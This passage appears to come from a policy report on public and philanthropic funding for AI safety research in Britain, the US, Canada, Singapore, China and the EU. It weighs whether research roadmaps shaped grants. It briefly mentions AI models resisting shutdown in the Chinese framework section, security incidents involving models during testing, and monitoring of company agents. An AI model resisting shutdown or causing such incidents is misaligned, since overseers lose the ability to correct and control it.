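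Some of this money may also overlap with the institute's own £66 million budget. If the institute pays for part of a grant scheme from that budget, adding the scheme to the budget counts that part twice. Money from UKRI and ARIA, two of the Alignment Project's partners, could also be counted twice, because both get their funding from the government's research budget.

### American money for AI in science

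The American $5 billion is for using AI to do science, so it is easy to misuse as a measure of spending on AI safety research. It belongs to the Genesis Mission, a White House effort to promote American dominance in AI, which had no defined budget when the White House announced it in November 2025. The money will pay for research awards, scientific datasets and facilities. A chemist who trains a model to predict how a drug behaves could apply, and the work might have nothing to do with whether AI is safe.

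The money may not be new either. Kovac reported that it will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, at a time when federal research funding as a whole is due to fall. If an agency has to spend more on AI for science while its budget shrinks, it must spend less on something else. That could include safety research, though nothing in the announcement singles it out for cuts.

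American plans are also an unreliable guide to actual grants at present. At a congressional hearing in July 2026, lawmakers asked about nearly $1 billion in National Science Foundation grants the administration had held up, and about "very large discrepancies" between planned and actual spending for the year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, replied that he did not know the details and said the foundation had to be "more deliberative" about what it funds. The administration has also proposed a rule that would let political appointees, instead of scientific reviewers, decide which proposals receive money. A safety researcher with an excellent proposal on a subject the White House has called a priority could therefore still wait a long time for a grant, or lose it for reasons unrelated to the proposal's quality.

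A complete American total would also include the National Science Foundation's spending on safe machine learning, the cost of CAISI, and spending on defence research, including anything DARPA has spent on the interpretability programme in the 2025 Action Plan. Some of the defence spending may be secret, so a total built from public records would probably be too low.

If American agencies spent 1% of the $5 billion on making sure that scientific AI systems were safe, that would be $50 million. This is more than the Alignment Project's entire first round of £27 million, which is about $36 million at the exchange rate Reuters used in October.

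### Why other countries' figures are hard to compare

In Canada, the EU, Singapore and China, the main difficulty is separating safety research from the larger programmes that contain it.

Canada's case is the simplest because CIFAR's grants are separate from government-directed research. The Alignment Project is best compared with those grants alone, not with the Canadian institute's whole budget.

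The EU funds this research through at least two channels, the AI Office's contracts for tests and the much larger Horizon Europe programme, which includes ELSA. Horizon Europe's budget is far too big to use as a measure of safety spending. Britain alone expects to contribute £8.7 billion to EU programmes between 2026/27 and 2029/30, according to DSIT, but that includes money for Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, and most of the rest will go to subjects such as medicine and energy.

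Responsible AI is only one part of Singapore's national plan for AI research, so the plan's total would overstate what the country spends on safety. Using the budget of Singapore's safety institute instead would leave out safety work at other universities and laboratories.

China is the hardest case because *anquan* is a broad term and funders also pay for some research on AI risk under other headings. Depending on the search terms, an analyst could get a total far too high or far too low from the same list of grants.

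### Public money beside private money

Philanthropists and companies fund the same kind of research, sometimes on the same scale as governments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reported in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* that 11 grantees had received more than $5 million between them. That is about as much as the British government set aside for the first phase of its systemic safety scheme. The average grant was about $455,000 (£340,000), somewhat less than the Alignment Project's average. The fund had asked for proposals on subjects including biosecurity and the evaluation of AI agents.

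Companies' own spending is much larger, but it is hard to tell how much of it goes to safety. According to Reuters, Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in 2025. If 1% of that went to safety research, it would come to more than $120 million, compared with a planned annual budget of about $80 million for Britain's entire AI Security Institute. The real percentage could be higher or lower, and the $12 billion includes the cost of running a business with paying customers.

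Part of the problem is deciding what counts as safety spending. A company that wanted to look responsible could count the whole cost of training on human feedback as safety, while a strict accountant might count it all as product development. Governments face a milder version of this choice, as the October package shows, but companies have more to gain from a generous definition, and outsiders cannot check their accounts.

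The same amount of money also buys different things for companies and universities. A company's researchers use computers their employer already owns, while a university team has to pay for computing power or hope for credits, though its researchers usually cost less to employ. A grant of £450,000 could pay a mathematician and two junior colleagues to work on the theory of debate for about two years, but it would cover very little of the cost of training a frontier model. Public grants therefore achieve the most on problems that need people more than computers, which include much of the theoretical work that companies have neglected.

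## Did the roadmaps change where the money went?

Two roadmaps have probably influenced which projects won grants. The UK institute's agenda shaped the Alignment Project, and the *International AI Safety Report* guided Canada's first safety grants. There is much less evidence that a roadmap increased total funding. Britain's largest increase followed a year of security incidents.

A roadmap redirects money if a funder pays for work that it would otherwise have ignored or supported less. Nobody can observe what the funder would have done without the document, so the evidence has to be indirect. Four tests help:

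- *Timing*: the document came out before the funder settled its budget.
- *Citation*: the funding call cites the document or copies its categories.
- *Shift*: the mix of funded topics then moved towards the document's priorities.
- *Rival causes*: nothing else explains the shift equally well.

The hardest test is ruling out other causes. People who write priority lists often know what funders are planning, so a list can match later grants without having caused any of them.

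In the table, "open" marks questions that only a systematic reading of funding calls and grant records could answer.

| Roadmap and money | Timing | Citation | Shift | Rival causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK agenda and the Alignment Project | Doubtful | Passes | Passes | Fails, because one institute wrote both |
| UK agenda and Canadian grants within that project | Passes | Passes | Open | Partly passes |
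| *International AI Safety Report* and Canada's first grants | Doubtful | Passes | No earlier grants to compare | Doubtful |
| Singapore Consensus and Singapore's 2025 grant call | Fails | Fails | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| US Action Plan and federal grants | Passes for later budgets | Open | Open | Open |
| Chinese safety framework and explainability grants | Fails | Open | Open | Open |

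### Britain's agenda and the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project opened twelve weeks after the UK's AISI published its research agenda in May 2025, but the plan to spend money probably came before both. In a separate agenda published a day after the main one, AISI's alignment team already told outside researchers that they could apply for grants, and AISI described funding them as part of its method. The team's agenda therefore partly described how it intended to spend money.

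The call passes the citation test. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required applicants to choose which of the fund's research priorities their proposal mostly addressed, and reviewers scored proposals partly on how they would advance those priorities. The priorities closely follow the alignment team's agenda. In May the team said it wanted to fund complexity theory, and in the call's page on the subject, *Computational Complexity Theory*, the institute asks for formal guarantees about methods of supervising more capable AI systems, which had been the team's initial focus.

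Neither the guidance nor the official government listing for The Alignment Project cites the *International AI Safety Report*, the Singapore Consensus or any other international roadmap. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, which introduced the AI Security Institute's priorities to researchers, referred them to other lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research.

The mix of funded topics also changed. The AI Security Institute's first scheme funded 20 projects to protect critical infrastructure and societal systems, according to the institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. The Alignment Project then funded three times as many, all on alignment or control. These were additional projects, so funding for alignment grew without the institute having to cancel its infrastructure work.

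The weakness of this case is that the same institute wrote both the agenda and the call. If it had kept its agenda private, its staff would probably have written much the same call. The institute's ideas certainly affected where the money went, but publishing them as a roadmap may have made little difference.

The earlier scheme may have influenced the agenda. In its notice for the *Systemic Safety Grants*, the AI Safety Institute said it wanted to "crowdsource ideas" about the problems AI would cause for societal systems, and the following year it made societal resilience one of its research areas. Reading the 300 applications may have helped the institute learn which problems mattered.

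### Canada names its roadmap

Canada is the clearest example of a funder publicly adopting an international document. When the government announced its safety institute in November 2024, CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) named the international report, under an earlier title, as the "initial roadmap" for choosing research priorities. The report was still guiding the choice of early topics in February 2025, according to Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*.

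The government had already decided to create the programme when the announcement came. The report could therefore affect how CIFAR divided the money, but the announcement is not good evidence that the report persuaded ministers to provide it.

Some of the topics were also public by the time the first full edition came out. Hemmadi's (2025) article on the report's release listed subjects the Canadian programme would support, including identifying AI-generated content, training models on machine-made data, and privacy in health care. CIFAR could have taken these from the report's interim version of May 2024. It could also have got similar advice from Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, held a CIFAR research chair and co-directed one of CIFAR's programmes.

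Citations of the international report are also weak evidence of its influence, because it covers so many risks that almost any safety project would fit one of its sections. CIFAR awarded ten one-year grants in June 2025 (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). A reader of the report could have explained afterwards why each grant was relevant but could not have predicted which ten CIFAR would choose. The influence of a narrower document, such as the British problem list, is easier to trace because the document excludes more projects.

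CIFAR soon departed from the report's largely technical focus. In October 2025, its *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* invited proposals led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities.

The best evidence that a roadmap moved another organisation's money is that CIFAR committed C$1 million in February 2026 to four Canadian projects within the British-led Alignment Project (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). CIFAR did not write the British priorities, so the objection about shared authorship is weaker here. The sum was also large for the Canadian programme, which awarded C$2.4 million in all of 2025. But CIFAR had already funded research on aligning AI through debate, one of the British team's main subjects, and might have supported similar projects without the British priorities.

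### Singapore: a match that came too early

A grant call can cover the same subjects as a roadmap without being influenced by it, as happened in Singapore in 2025. The *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025), from the national AI programme, AI Singapore, has a theme called "Control of Agents", which covers alignment, safety and evaluation. The Singapore Consensus includes all of these subjects, but AI Singapore announced the call on 15 April 2025, eleven days before the meeting that discussed the Consensus.

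The call does not cite a roadmap. Besides agents, its themes are discrimination, copyright and social resilience, and applicants could not propose other themes. If AI Singapore had announced the same call two months later, the theme on agents would have looked like an early success for the Consensus.

Singapore's government made a larger announcement in January 2026, after the first Consensus. It said it would put more than S$1 billion into public AI research through 2030, with responsible AI among the priorities (The Nation, *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research*, 2026). The timing makes influence from the Consensus more plausible, but "responsible AI" is too broad to trace to a list of technical problems. Some of the money also comes from the existing national research plan (Lee, *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years*, 2026).

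A web search found no grant calls that cite the Consensus. This is weak evidence, because one search could easily miss a call in another language or a document inside an application portal. Bengio and colleagues hope the 2026 edition will inform research funding, but its executive summary does not mention any grants that resulted from the first edition. Funders have also had only a few months to respond to the 2026 edition.

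### The United States and China

The US Action Plan came out in July 2025, early enough to affect the 2027 and 2028 budgets. Finding out whether it did would require comparing funding calls and awards from DARPA and the National Science Foundation before and after that date. The most useful evidence would be the launch of the promised programme on interpretability and control, because the plan describes it specifically.

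In the American case, a citation alone would be less convincing evidence that a roadmap redirected money, because agencies have an obvious reason to mention the president's priorities whatever they fund, and researchers can relabel an existing project as robustness work. Showing an effect would require evidence that the grants themselves changed.

The Alignment Project opened a week after the Action Plan, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the White House had just called for similar funding. The plan cannot plausibly have caused the British fund, since a week is too short to assemble an international coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists.

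In China, the National Natural Science Foundation was already funding explainability research when the first safety framework called for it, so the framework did not start that work, though it may have helped keep it going.

Shutdown resistance would be a better test of influence, because the Chinese framework did not describe it in detail until September 2026. The case for influence would be much stronger if the science ministry's next project guidelines included stop mechanisms that withstand such resistance and earlier guidelines had not. Even then, the incidents that prompted the framework's description could have influenced the ministry directly.

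### Ministers, incidents and companies

Ministers can change a funder's priorities before its researchers publish anything. Britain's £5 million Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025, nineteen days after the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and two months before the institute published its agenda. The UK government presented the fund as reinforcing the institute's "renewed security focus". The change of political direction therefore explains the fund better than the agenda does. In the United States, a change of president had a similar effect on the annual research memoranda.

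Security incidents are the best explanation for Britain's October 2026 package. Until then, the government had no plan to increase the institute's budget, although it already had the institute's own agenda, two editions of the *International AI Safety Report* and two Singapore lists.

The UK promised another £120 million after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that those incidents had put pressure on governments to act. In its account of the security spending, HM Treasury justified the package by pointing to cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats, and did not cite a research agenda.

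The roadmaps could still have affected what the government bought. After an incident, ministers want to announce something quickly, and officials can more easily propose an idea that experts have already worked out. The package includes a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and the Singapore list had called for defensive tools of this kind three months earlier. But cyber security officials could easily have thought of such tools without an international conference.

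The package also includes £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. The *International AI Safety Report* had identified a gap in this research, so the spending matches the report's subject and appears to pass the timing test. However, the Treasury explained it as a response to workers' concerns about being replaced. Wanting to reassure voters would be enough reason for a government to fund such a study, even without the report.

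Company money is a less likely explanation for the Alignment Project's priorities. OpenAI, the largest contributor among those whose amounts are public, joined after the institute had published its priorities and received applications. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were involved from the start, so they had more opportunity to influence the call, though this doesn't show that they did.

Companies may have had more influence over the choice of winners. The institute told applicants in its guidance that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", but it mentioned only expert reviewers and a moderation board when it announced the awards. It is unclear whether any company used this option. Publishing the funders' scores, or at least naming the funders that gave any, would show whether a proposal that companies disliked could still win.

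More than one of these cases involves shared authorship. According to the AI Security Institute, Bengio is one of the advisers who guide the Alignment Project's direction and research focus. He also leads the international report and helps steer the Singapore list. A match between these documents and the funded projects could therefore come from his advice, the documents, or the research that persuaded him.

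### Influence without a grant

Some effects of a roadmap would never appear in a government's grant records. In its 2025 agenda, AISI listed its main routes to impact as informing governments, turning findings into standards and protocols, and testing models with the companies that build them. AISI can do all three without paying outside researchers.

China offers the best evidence that roadmaps can influence spending through standards, because its standards committee began turning the first safety framework into standards within months. A company that tests its products against a new standard is spending its own money on a government priority, even if no ministry awards a grant.

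The UK's AI Security Institute planned to study the monitoring of AI systems inside companies, and by July 2026 it was testing companies' internal monitors. It has also expanded its collaboration with Google DeepMind through a new research agreement. Through this work, its agenda affects companies in practice, though they also had their own reasons to want monitors after their agents caused incidents.

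The best-documented philanthropic call relies mostly on the funders' own ideas. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* names three papers that inspired it, and neither international roadmap is among them. The papers are by Google DeepMind, ARIA and the foundation itself, which are all behind the fund. The second Singapore list gives much more space to interacting agents than the first, but it came out in July 2026, after the call's first webinar on 30 June. ARIA is a public agency, so a government research plan did influence this call, but ARIA was helping to pay for it.

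Other philanthropic funders wrote their own lists of research priorities. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) credits experts from academia, industry and non-profits with informing its agenda. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* has five research areas, including attacks on machine learning systems and model transparency. Much of this overlaps with government priorities, but that could easily be because the same researchers advised both funders and governments.

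Britain's AI Security Institute wanted to bring in people from other fields, and its list of winners suggests that it did. The institute describes a project in which economists at Yale and MIT will apply the theory of incentives to controlling AI. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes one project that will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, and another that will study what data an agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

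Some grant winners were already committed to their subject. LawZero won a grant for Scientist AI, an approach the alignment team had listed in May 2025 among existing work with similar aims. The grant may have let LawZero do more or work faster, but it didn't lead LawZero to take up the problem. A grant that draws in an economist who would otherwise have studied auctions is better evidence that funding changed what researchers work on.

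### What evaluations exist

Canada's programme published a review of its first year, which Davidson (2026) summarised in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*. It reports 12 projects and calls them "groundbreaking". The review appeared in January 2026, when the first ten projects still had months left on the one-year grants announced the previous June. The programme was also reviewing its own work. The review is a useful record of what CIFAR funded, but it came too early to judge the results.

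Under the Alignment Project's more specific procedure, grant holders submit a report when their project ends, and the team checks it against the agreed outcomes. This should show whether a mathematician delivered the promised proof, but not whether the proof made any AI system safer or whether the mathematician would have worked on alignment without the grant.

The Wilson Center's independent audit of the US Action Plan measures how many recommendations the government carried out. An agency could complete a recommendation by publishing a document, without changing any grants. To determine whether the roadmap redirected funding, an evaluation would have to estimate what funders would have supported without it.

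### What would settle the question

The most useful data would be grant records sorted by topic, covering several years before and after each roadmap. Public records are often too general for this. For example, the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database lists the federal contribution to CIFAR as one entry, whose stated purpose is to support innovation in emerging technologies. An analyst would need CIFAR's own project descriptions to find out how much went to topics such as alignment or the detection of AI-generated content.

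A good way to estimate a roadmap's effect on funding would be to compare topics that gained prominence between editions with topics that lost it. The 2026 Singapore list gave evaluation awareness its own heading and dropped its section on model organisms. Suppose that over the next two years, a group of funders increased evaluation awareness from 4% to 10% of its safety grants and model organisms from 6% to 7%. The difference between the two increases, five percentage points, would be a rough estimate of the list's effect.

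The estimate would be misleading if evaluation awareness was already becoming more popular. For example, if its share had risen from 1% to 4% in the two years before publication, the list was probably following the field. Analysts should also look at funders with little connection to the list, because a similar increase among them would suggest that everyone was reacting to the same change in AI models.

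The British institute may already have the best data for a study of this kind. It asked more than 800 applicants to choose a research priority and list up to five relevant pieces of earlier work. The institute could publish the number of applications and awards in each area, along with the share of applicants who had worked on alignment before. These figures would show what researchers wanted to study as well as what the institute chose to fund, without naming anyone who was turned down.

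Officials could provide the remaining evidence by publishing the dates of budget decisions and early drafts of funding calls. If officials first added a topic to a draft after reading a roadmap, and cited the roadmap in their notes as the reason, that would be much stronger evidence than a matching phrase in the final call.
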